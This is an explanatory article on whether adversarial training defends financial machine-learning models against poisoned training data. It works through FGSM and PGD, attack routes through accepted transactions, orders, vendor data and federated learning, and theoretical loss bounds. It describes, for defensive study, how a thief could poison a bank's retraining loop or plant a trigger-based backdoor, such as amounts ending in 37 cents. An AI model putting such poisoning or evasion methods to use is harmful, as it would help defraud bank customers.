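# Adversarial training as a defence against poisoned data in quantitative finance models

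## Data poisoning, adversarial training and financial models

In a data poisoning attack, someone corrupts a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way that suits them. Adversarial training defends a model by training it on examples deliberately altered to make it err. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers from inputs manipulated after training, and some have since proposed it as a defence against poisoned training data. Defending against poisoning matters to banks, lenders and trading firms because they keep retraining their models on transactions, prices and orders that outsiders produce.

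In a *retraining loop*, the inputs a deployed model accepts become its next training data. A thief can exploit this loop to poison a bank's fraud detector. The thief first uses malware on a customer's computer to watch the customer's payments for some weeks, then sends a transfer from the account at an hour when the customer usually pays bills, for slightly more than the usual amount. If the detector scores the transfer as legitimate, the money leaves and the bank stores the transfer among its legitimate records. At the next update, the bank retrains the detector on those records, which makes it more likely to accept similar transfers, so the thief can try a larger one. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated attacks of this kind on data from an Italian bank. The false labels come from the bank's own system, so the attacker doesn't need to access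 its database or choose labels.

When the thief sends the transfer, it is an *evasion*, an input altered at prediction time so that an already trained model misjudges it. This doesn't change the detector's parameters. Once the transfer enters the training data under the wrong label, it is *poisoning*, and training on it changes the parameters.

*Targeted poisoning* changes a model's output on chosen cases and leaves its overall performance nearly intact. It suits a thief who wants a bank's fraud detector to make errors on a few accounts, since widespread errors would alert the bank. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, contrasts it with indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise the error rate everywhere.

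The thief could instead send many small transfers whose amounts all end in 37 cents, so that the retrained detector learns to treat that ending as a sign of legitimacy. It would then pass any transfer ending in 37 cents, whatever else was odd about it. This is a *backdoor*, a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs, since the trigger has to be in both.

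The original bank case does not fit these definitions perfectly. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes targeted poisoning in the image literature as taking effect on a specific input that nobody has modified. But the thief also crafts the later transfers, so each round after the first mixes poisoning with new evasion. If a defence reduces the stolen sum, it may have stopped either the poisoning or the evasion.

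The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the features but not the algorithm. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST warns that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

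### The models at issue

Credit-scoring models use an application and a payment history to estimate whether a borrower will default. Fraud detectors score how suspicious each transaction is. Both work on tables with one row per applicant or transaction. The columns are either *raw features*, such as the amount and time of a transfer, which an outsider can influence directly, or *engineered features*, such as a customer's average spending over a month, which the institution computes from the raw ones.

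Return-forecasting models predict a price's next movement from its past. Order-book models do this over much shorter horizons. *TensorLOB* (2026) defines a limit order book as a record of the outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset at multiple price levels. These models usually predict whether the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, will rise, fall or stay the same.

These forecasts are weak even without manipulation. The model in *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (2026) takes in 512 order-book messages and predicts the direction of the average mid-price over the next 100. Its balanced accuracy is 47.2%, while guessing among the three classes would give about 33%. Because this margin is small, a defence that lowers accuracy on unmanipulated data (the model's *clean performance*) by a few points may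 remove most of the model's value.

Quantitative finance uses several kinds of model. Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost combine the outputs of many decision trees, each a sequence of threshold tests on the input columns. Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the best known, process a series one step at a time and carry forward a memory of earlier steps. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series, and transformers weigh each position in a sequence against the others. The choice of model affects the defence because adversarial training usually needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A tree ensemble's output is constant between thresholds, so this gradient is zero almost everywhere.

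In practice, the models are part of larger systems. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe pipelines that retrain continuously and automatically trigger actions, such as blocking a transaction or rebalancing a portfolio, with little human oversight. An error introduced by poisoning can therefore persist and spread before anyone reviews it.

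### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the data as they come. Standard adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after an imagined attacker has done the worst it can to each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

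Here $x$ is an input, such as the features of one transfer, and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that examples come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. $\delta$ is the change that the imagined attacker adds to the input, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the *perturbation budget*. Usually $\mathcal{S}$ is a box, meaning that no feature may change by more than some $\varepsilon$.

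The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs that attack produces. The label $y$ stays fixed, so the model learns to give the right answer for the perturbed input. If the inner maximum is small for some example, no change inside $\mathcal{S}$ can do much harm there, but this guarantee does not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. A box is also a doubtful choice of $\mathcal{S}$ for financial data, because many points inside it are not *feasible perturbations*, which are changes that a real attacker could make and that leave a valid record.

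For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so practitioners approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The sign of each component of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to that feature raises the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trains on a weighted average of the losses on the original example and its FGSM version, with equal weights in its experiments.

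FGSM is fast because it treats the loss as a straight slope. On a curved loss, the best direction at the start may not be the best one halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

If a step leaves the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ moves the point to the nearest one in the set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed, not for finding the best attack, and reports that the iterated version gave better results.

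How close PGD comes to the true maximum loss has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that other attacks that use only gradients will not do significantly better. They also trained networks against PGD, without poisoning any of the training data. Under the strongest evasion attacks they tried, these networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

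### One FGSM step by hand

A logistic model with two features can be worked through by hand. Let $x_1$ be the size of a transfer relative to what the customer usually sends, and $x_2$ the extent of the customer's payment history with the recipient, both on a standardised scale. The model computes a score $z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and converts it into a probability of fraud, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An unusually large transfer raises this probability, and a more extensive payment history with the recipient lowers it. With $y=+1$ for fraud and $y=-1$ for legitimate, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$.

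Take a fraudulent transfer at $x = (1.0,\ 0.2)$.

1. The score is $z = 2 - 0.2 - 1 = 0.8$, so the probability of fraud is 0.69 and the model flags the transfer. The loss is 0.37.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-0.69)\times(2,-1) = (-0.62,\ +0.31)$. A smaller amount and a longer history would each raise the loss.
3. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM moves both features by 0.3 in those directions, to $x' = (0.7,\ 0.5)$.
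4. The new score is $1.4 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.1$. The probability of fraud falls to 0.475, the loss doubles to 0.74, and at a threshold of one half the transfer passes.

Adversarial training then updates the model on $x'$, keeping the label "fraud". One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights from $(2,-1)$ to about $(2.18,-0.87)$ and the constant from $-1$ to about $-0.74$. The disguised transfer's score rises to about 0.36, a fraud probability of 0.59, so the detector flags it.

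Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the FGSM step is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the box does more damage. The step lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. That sum grows with the number of features, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Their logistic model for distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99%.

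The calculation also assumes that a thief can change both features freely. A thief can choose a lower amount, but can lengthen the payment history only by sending earlier payments, which the detector also scores.

### Three procedures with one name

The hand calculation shows *standard adversarial training*, which hardens a model against evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it cut one type of network's error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% and 90.4% error in two variants), so the worst-case direction matters. NIST lists the method among the most promising mitigations for evasion but notes that it reduces accuracy.

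*Poison-simulating training* has a different attacker in view. A targeted poisoner cannot choose the parameters and need not touch the input that the model will later misjudge. The poisoner alters training records $x_p$ and waits for training to do the rest. Geiping and colleagues write the poisoner's problem, with the arguments here in the same order as above, as

$$\min_{x_p} L\big(\theta(x_p),\,x_t,\,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

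Here $x_t$ is the target case and $y_t$ is the false label that the attacker wants for it. The sum runs over all $N$ training examples, including the poisoned ones. This is an optimisation inside an optimisation, because to judge a candidate poison the attacker has to work out what model would result from training on it.

The defence of Geiping and colleagues simulates a less computationally demanding version of that attack in every training batch. It randomly splits the batch into stand-in poisons and stand-in targets, and gives the targets false labels. It then takes a few attack steps (five in their implementation) to alter the poisons, within a limit on how much they can change, so that training on them would push the model towards those false labels. Finally, the model trains on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their original labels. The defender doesn't need a vetted clean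 dataset or any knowledge of the real target.

The remaining use of adversarial training involves no attacker. In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) used it to try to reduce overfitting in a forecasting model. They argue that because prices are noisy, a model should give the same forecast when a day's features change slightly. They computed the small change to the values in an LSTM's last internal layer that most increases its loss, then trained on the original and changed versions together. No trader could make this change directly, because it isn't applied to prices.

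Adversarial training raised accuracy from 54.90% to 57.20% on a dataset of 88 US stocks, where random noise gave 55.08%, and from 51.94% to 53.05% on a second dataset. These are respectable gains for stock prediction, but the test window for the first dataset covers only three months, and the adversarial version had two extra settings to tune. Feng and colleagues also report better robustness, but only against the kind of perturbations used in training.

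The usage is still current. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) applies worst-case training to networks that learn to hedge options, to see whether they cope when market conditions shift, and finds gains that depend on the stock. (In forecasting papers such as *ForecastGAN* (2025) the phrase can also refer to generative adversarial networks, which pit two networks against each other and are another thing again.)

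Success at one of these does not imply success at the others, as the hand-worked transfer shows. Suppose the original detector accepted the disguised version at $(0.7,\ 0.5)$ and the bank filed it as legitimate, so its label at the next retraining is $y=-1$. Standard adversarial training now looks for the change that most raises the loss *under that label*, so the signs reverse, and the amount goes up by 0.3 while the history goes down by 0.3. The result is $(1.0,\ 0.2)$, the thief's original undisguised fraud, and the procedure trains the detector to classify it as legitimate. One record will not noticeably change a model that learns from hundreds of thousands, and correctly labelled frauds nearby counteract its effect. Still, the method works against evasion because it keeps the given label, and when that label is false, keeping it extends the poisoning to nearby inputs.

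Training a model to resist evasion can still help against poisoning. When a bank repeatedly retrains its fraud detector on new transactions, a fraudulent transfer must get past the detector before it can corrupt the training data, so a detector that is harder to evade takes in less poison. Geiping and colleagues also cite earlier work in which standard adversarial training gave some protection against poisoned data but reduced performance. Paladini and colleagues doubt that this approach carries over to bank fraud, because real fraudsters choose the amount and time of a transfer and the bank computes the other features, whereas standard adversarial training adds noise to the features directly. Resistance to simulated poison also puts no bound on what an altered input can do at prediction time.

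Forecast accuracy is the weakest evidence that adversarial training protects a model from poisoned data. Targeted poisoning barely changes average performance, so a poisoned model could show the same two-point gain on a test set and still fail on the cases the attacker chose.

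## How attackers can reach the training data of financial models

Standard adversarial training assumes that records are genuine and correctly labelled, and that an attacker can only shift their features within the perturbation budget. Poisoners often add records, change labels or edit the model itself instead, depending on how they get in.

NIST sorts attackers by what they control, which may be the training records, their labels, the inputs at prediction time, the model's parameters or the source code of the training program. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker can add or change training records but cannot control their labels. NIST considers this realistic where the attacker has no access to the labelling process, as is usually the case in a bank.

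### Transactions that a bank accepts

A fraudster with access to a customer's account can add records to the bank's files but can't alter or relabel existing ones. Paladini and colleagues let their simulated attacker choose the number, timing and size of the transfers but not their labels. Any fraudulent transfer that the detector misses is wrongly labelled legitimate. Clean-label attacks on image classifiers usually leave the labels correct, so defences built for those attacks may not work here.

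The attacker needs malware or stolen credentials for each victim, and a substitute detector on which to test transfers before sending them. Training the substitute requires real bank transfers, which Paladini and colleagues admit are hard to get because banks don't publish their data. Each attempt is risky, since one flagged transfer puts the victim's account on hold. But the attacker keeps the money from every transfer that gets through, and so profits while poisoning the data. The attacker also needs access at prediction time, because the aim of corrupting the detector is to get larger transfers past it later.

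The simulation assumes that only the detector can protect a victim. Paladini and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that bank staff usually review only flagged transactions. But customers also read their statements, and a customer who disputes a transfer gives the bank a reason to correct the label. The corrected record then helps the detector catch similar transfers.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough transactions to affect training, because a production system processes so many every day. The paper therefore concentrates on evasion. One of its four authors works at the payment company Worldline. Yet Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, said in NIST's press release for an earlier edition that controlling a few dozen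 training samples can be enough to affect training.

Both claims can be true, because the amount of poison needed depends on what the attacker wants to change. One of the datasets that Paladini and colleagues use contains 470,950 transfers by 58,504 customers, or about eight per customer. Five fraudulent transfers would be about 0.001% of that dataset, but more than a third of the average customer's history once the bank had added them. Five might be enough to get the detector to accept larger transfers from one account, but raising the error rate for everyone would take far more. NIST describes attacks on a *subpopulation*, a group of records with some features in common, in which the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of the group.

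Some of the damage to a single account may come from changes in the model's inputs rather than from poisoning. An accepted fraud raises engineered features such as the customer's average spending, even if nobody retrains the detector. The next large transfer then looks less unusual to the same model. Researchers have to rule out this effect before attributing the losses to retraining.

The same route is slower in credit scoring. The lender learns the label only when the borrower repays or defaults, so a group trying to teach the model that a certain kind of application is safe would have to take out loans and repay them with interest. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists this kind of exploitation in its catalogue of AI risks, warning that fraudsters can feed misleading information to credit-scoring and trading models that learn continuously.

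### Orders and trades in the market record

Anyone who can trade can add records to the market's history. Traders can also move the prices that other people respond to, though they can't rewrite other people's orders. They may even be able to change labels, because a program usually computes a forecasting model's labels from later prices.

The order-book model described earlier reads 512 messages and predicts the direction of the average mid-price over the next 100. If the training windows advance one message at a time, a single planted order appears in the inputs of up to 512 windows and in the label calculations of up to 100 earlier windows. Its effect on each label is small. An order that lifts the mid-price by half a cent for one message raises a 100-message average by only 0.005 cents. To flip many labels, the attacker would have to keep orders in the book for longer, at the risk that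 somebody trades against them.

The attacker therefore pays fees, takes on unwanted positions and risks prosecution for market manipulation. The attacker also has to guess which firms will train on the data, and when, and must be in the market when the poisoned model trades to profit from it. A backdoor is even harder to use, because the attacker has to reproduce the trigger in a live order book that other traders keep changing.

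### Purchased data, news and labels

Financial firms buy much of their data. According to FINOS, an attacker could compromise feeds of market data, credit references and the watchlists that banks use for identity and money-laundering checks. Traders also buy *alternative data*, such as satellite images, card-spending figures and counts of social media posts, for early signs of how a company is doing.

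An intruder in a vendor's systems can alter existing records as well as add new ones. This takes a break-in or an accomplice, but a single change may reach all the vendor's customers. False news stories and posts are much cheaper to produce. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used to train large models. A firm that buys a curated feed is less exposed than one that collects text from the open web. An attacker who uses this route for targeted poisoning needs no access at prediction time if the target case will occur anyway, such as a forecast for one company on its results day.

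Breaking into a database and editing it is the route that can come closest to what standard adversarial training assumes. If the intruder makes small changes to numbers in existing records and the labels stay correct, the poisoned records look like the ones the method trains on. But the intruder has little reason to keep the changes within the defender's perturbation budget, except to get past data checks.

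Surveys sometimes classify attacks on input data as poisoning even when the model never changes. For example, Zeng and colleagues classify one method as feature-level poisoning that alters a few recent values in a price series so that a forecast follows a path the attacker chooses. The forecasting model it attacks is fixed and known, so the attack is evasion. The false prices could poison a model only if the model later trained on them.

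Changing labels directly usually takes an insider or an intruder, though customers can influence some labels by reporting genuine payments as fraud. Zeng and colleagues conclude that attacks on labels and features need more access to upstream data than attacks that add records. The label-flipping experiments they describe change 5% or 10% of the training labels. In the bank dataset above, 5% would be about 23,500 transfers, far more than a fraudster could plausibly get relabelled through false complaints. Relabelling a few chosen records is more realistic and would suit targeted poisoning better.

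Standard adversarial training has no answer to false labels, as the worked example with the disguised transfer showed.

### Jointly trained and downloaded models

Banks see only their own customers' transactions, so some may want to train a fraud detector together. In *federated learning*, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model updates to a central server, which combines them. Zeng and colleagues point out that the server can't inspect the data behind an update, so it has to rely on statistical checks of the updates. A malicious participant can send any update that passes those checks.

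To poison a shared model, an attacker has to be a participant or break into one. NIST reports that attacks meant to degrade the whole model usually require control of a large percentage of participants, and that most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop contributing regularly. These findings are less reassuring for a small group of banks than for a network of a million phones, where each phone has almost no weight, because one bank in a group of ten may supply a tenth of the updates in every round.

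A firm can also acquire a model that someone has already poisoned. Cinà and colleagues distinguish between firms that download and adapt a pretrained model and firms that outsource training altogether. Both can check the model's accuracy on their own data, but a backdoor may leave that accuracy intact. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes poisoned transaction-sequence models that are very likely to pass a test against the genuine model. The attack either changes the model's weights or gives it several output branches.

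The table compares the routes.

| Route | What the attacker can do | Main cost | Access at prediction time | Fit with standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted transactions | Add records, which get false labels if the detector misses them | Hijacked accounts, or loans repaid with interest | Yes, to send later frauds | Poor against the poison, though it may block the evasion that comes first |
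| Orders and trades | Add messages, and shift labels through later prices | Fees, unwanted positions, prosecution | Usually, to profit or to show a trigger | Poor |
| Vendor, news and alternative data | Add or alter records | A break-in, or false public content | Only for a backdoor | Closest, if changes are small and labels correct |
| Labels | Relabel records | An insider, an intrusion or false complaints | Only for a backdoor | None |
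| Joint training | Send false model updates, or poison local data | Membership, or a break-in at a member | Only for a backdoor | None for false updates |
| Downloaded or outsourced models | Change parameters or code | Becoming or corrupting a supplier | Only for a backdoor | None |

Poison-simulating training suits a vendor intrusion better than the standard method does, because it simulates an attacker who alters existing records before training. It doesn't simulate a fraudster whose new records have false labels.

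### Has anyone poisoned a financial model in use?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of attackers poisoning a financial model's training data. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, none of them in finance. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, would misclassify it. Cinà and colleagues also list attacks on other chatbots, a search engine's auto-complete feature and Google's image search. FINOS's page on data poisoning links to research and explainers but cites no incident at a financial firm.

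The Gmail case most resembles a bank's retraining loop, since the filter kept learning from messages that outsiders sent. It also gives some support to Lunghi and colleagues, because those attackers needed an enormous number of messages, and email costs almost nothing to send, while each fraudulent transfer needs a usable account.

By contrast, evasion for financial gain, where the attacker disguises the input without altering the model, is well documented. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. According to federal prosecutors, one man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past its checks as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

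Market-manipulation cases also show people deceiving trading programs. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. His program used large orders to fake supply or demand so that other traders would accept his smaller orders on the opposite side. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how a pricing program at the brokerage Timber Hill reacted to small trades, and profited by moving its quotes. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. False news can also move prices. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell for a few minutes.

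These episodes concern what people and programs did at the time. The misleading orders and prices presumably remained in historical datasets, and later models may have trained on them. No public evidence shows that any of those models learned a lasting error as a result. If one did, the contamination would be accidental unless the manipulator meant to influence later training.

Surveys of practitioners mostly record concern about poisoning rather than experience of it. Cinà and colleagues cite one in which poisoning was the largest concern for firms deploying machine learning. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* (2024) warns that poisoning can occur at any stage of AI development and the supply chain. According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *Treasury's Report on AI* (2024), Treasury held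 42 in-depth interviews with financial institutions, data providers, anti-fraud companies and others. These interviews drew on a broad range of informed opinion, but interviews about risks can't establish how often attacks happen.

### Why a case might go unseen

Routine performance monitoring may not reveal targeted poisoning. Paladini and colleagues write that the fraudulent transfers imitate the victim's normal behaviour, so a search for outliers won't find them. They also note that a slow attack might run for a long time before anyone saw performance fall significantly. Zeng and colleagues describe a demonstration on synthetic two-dimensional data in which an attacker added a few malicious records in each training round. The error rate was 0.73% at the tenth round and 30% at the fifteenth.

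Financial models also get worse without an attack, because customers change their habits and markets move. Firms retrain their models for this reason. An analyst who notices more missed frauds will probably suspect one of these changes before they suspect poisoning.

To prove that its data was poisoned, a firm would need the training data and model versions from before and after the suspected attack, which it may not have kept. It could then retrain the model without the suspect records and see whether the errors on the affected cases disappeared. NIST describes *poison forensics*, a technique that traces an attack back to the malicious training samples, but it starts only after someone has detected the attack in the deployed model.

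A firm that finds poisoning might not tell the public, and it may be unclear what the firm has to tell regulators. According to the US Financial Stability Oversight Council's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026), participants at an April meeting of the council asked for incident-reporting rules that are more consistent across agencies and clearer about which types of incident to report.

Poisoning may also be rare. NIST says that it is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. This seems to conflict with Oprea's remark that most attacks on AI systems are "fairly easy to mount", although a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to corrupt a model and still be hard to deliver. Criminals may have easier options. NIST reports that when researchers examined phishing pages that had troubled a commercial detector, they found that attackers had cropped,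 masked and blurred images instead of using optimisation methods. If such simple evasion works, a fraudster has little reason to spend months corrupting a model. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that poisoning is rare, but the evidence is weak because few firms could recognise it.

### What rules and guidance ask for

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy lists adversarial training as a defence against evasion, but not against poisoning. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". To reduce the risk, it suggests controlling access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping records of where the data came from and whether anyone has changed them. It also mentions *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one record can influence the model, but warns that this may lower accuracy. These measures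 can address added records and false labels, which standard adversarial training assumes are absent. The taxonomy doesn't require banks to adopt them.

US financial authorities have so far discussed poisoning in general terms. Mintz's *Treasury Department Warns Financial Institutions to Prepare for AI-Age Fraud* (2024), another law firm's summary, reports that Treasury lists poisoning alongside data leakage, evasion and model extraction as vulnerabilities to consider when adopting AI-based security tools. Treasury also calls for appropriate risk management during AI development, which leaves the choice of defence to the firm. The FSOC readout records participants' requests, which create no duties.

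Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components and adversarial examples. For systems that continue to learn after release, it also requires developers to deal with feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. That wording comes close to describing a retraining loop. The article doesn't name adversarial training or prescribe any particular technique.

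These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the credit scoring of individuals, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list doesn't mention trading models. Article 15 will therefore apply to a bank's consumer credit model. Under that entry it won't apply to the bank's fraud detector, even though outsiders can add records to the detector's training data with every transfer it accepts.

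## What theory says about adversarial training and poisoned data

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that standard adversarial training guarantees a bound on average loss under *delusive attacks*. These are a form of indiscriminate poisoning in which the attacker slightly changes the features of training records, but leaves the labels correct, to make the trained model as inaccurate as possible overall.

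Suppose that a clean training set has $N$ records $(x_i, y_i)$ and that the poisoner replaces each $x_i$ with some $\hat{x}_i$, changing no feature by more than $\varepsilon$. Then for any parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\hat{x}_i+\delta,y_i).$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the clean data, which the defender no longer has. The right side is the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, which standard adversarial training is designed to minimise. Reducing the adversarial loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean-data loss.

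The proof pairs each clean record with its poisoned version:

1. If $\hat{x}_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ in every feature, then $x_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}_i$. The clean record is therefore one of the points that the inner maximisation searches.
2. A maximum is at least as large as the value at any single point, so $L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\le\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\hat{x}_i+\delta,y_i)$.
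3. Averaging over all $N$ pairs gives the result.

Tao and colleagues state the theorem for whole distributions. They measure how far the poisoner has moved the data by the ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is at most $\varepsilon$ when the clean and poisoned data can be paired so that the two points in each pair have the same label and are no more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The proof does not depend on how the poisoner chose the changes, so the bound also holds against a white-box attacker who knows about the defence.

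Step 1 requires that the set of allowed changes also include the reverse of each change. A box meets this condition, but a set of feasible perturbations may not. For example, if an outsider can add enquiries to a credit file but can't delete them, the defender has to train against deletions, because deletions lead from the poisoned record back to the clean one.

### The bound for four borrowers

Suppose, for example, that a linear credit model has the score $z = 1.5x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is debt relative to income and $x_2$ is the length of the repayment record, both standardised. The label is $y=+1$ for a borrower who defaulted and $y=-1$ for one who repaid, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yz})$ as before. A larger $yz$ means a better prediction.

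The poisoner has a budget of 0.2 and exaggerates the data by giving defaulters more debt and shorter records, and borrowers who repaid less debt and longer records. As in the earlier hand calculation, the worst change lowers each $yz$ by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $0.2\times(1.5+1)=0.5$.

| Borrower | Outcome | Clean $(x_1,x_2)$ | $yz$, clean | $yz$, poisoned | $yz$, poisoned, after the worst change |
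|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | (1.2, −0.4) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| B | Defaulted | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| C | Repaid | (−0.6, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| D | Repaid | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| **Average loss** | | | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The model's loss is 0.18 on the poisoned data but 0.28 on the real borrowers. The adversarial loss on the poisoned data exactly equals the loss on the real borrowers, because the change that most increases the loss on each poisoned record happens to undo the poison.

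If the poisoner had instead moved every record the other way, making the borrowers harder to tell apart, the adversarial loss would be 0.62, which is still a valid upper bound but more than twice the true loss. If the defender had trained with a budget of only 0.1 against the original poison, the adversarial loss would be 0.23, which is below the true loss and so not an upper bound. Tao and colleagues also conclude that the bound is loose when the budget is too large and no longer holds when it is too small.

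### Why training against the bound helps, and what it costs

Tao and colleagues also analyse an artificial dataset in which each record has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Each weak feature averages $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. Every feature has random noise.

With 100 weak features, $\eta = 0.1$ and noise of standard deviation 1, their formulas give the best possible classifier an accuracy of 92%. A poisoner with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the average of every weak feature in the training data. A classifier that is optimal for the poisoned data is right only 50% of the time on clean cases, no better than chance. The best linear classifier under adversarial training with the same budget ignores the weak features and is right 84% of the time.

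The defender loses the remaining eight points even if nobody has poisoned the data, because a budget of 0.2 is also enough to reverse the weak features of clean records. A credit model may still have a few strong predictors to use, but a return-forecasting model may have only weak ones, and a budget large enough to reverse them all would leave it with nothing to learn from.

### When the conditions fail

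For a neural network, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the loss it reports may be lower than the true ceiling.

The inequality also covers only the records in the training set. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation to new cases and that they have no error bound for it. They also exclude sequential data, which most price and order-book models use, because a poisoner might exploit the dependence between one record and the next.

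Many of the attackers described earlier add records or change labels, which the theorem doesn't cover. The pairing argument can be extended to them, giving the two bounds below, which are derived here and are not in Tao and colleagues' paper. Let $A$ be the average adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

*Added records.* Suppose that a share $r$ of the poisoned dataset consists of new records, and that the rest are clean records moved within the budget. If the loss is never negative, leaving out the new records can only lower the total. The remaining records then give $(1-r)\times(\text{clean loss})\le A$, so

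$$\text{clean loss}\le\frac{A}{1-r}.$$

If 1% of the records are new, the ceiling rises by about 1%.

*Replaced or relabelled records.* Suppose instead that the poisoner has replaced or relabelled a share $r$ of the records. These no longer have a usable partner, so their clean originals could have any loss up to the maximum, $M$. The others obey the original inequality, which gives

$$\text{clean loss}\le A+rM.$$

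For an error rate, $M$ is 1, so relabelling 1% of the records adds one percentage point. The logistic loss has no maximum, so a defender who uses it would have to cap it first.

In the bank dataset described earlier, five fraudulent transfers among 470,950 would raise either ceiling by about 0.001% of its value or of $M$. The guarantee would barely change, even if the five transfers were enough to mislead the detector about their victim.

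### Averages and targets

A bound on average loss provides little protection against targeted poisoning. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, a thief targets 50 of them (0.05%), and the bank can prove that its detector misjudges at most 2% of customers, or 2,000. The detector could misjudge all 50 targets and another 1,950 customers without exceeding that limit.

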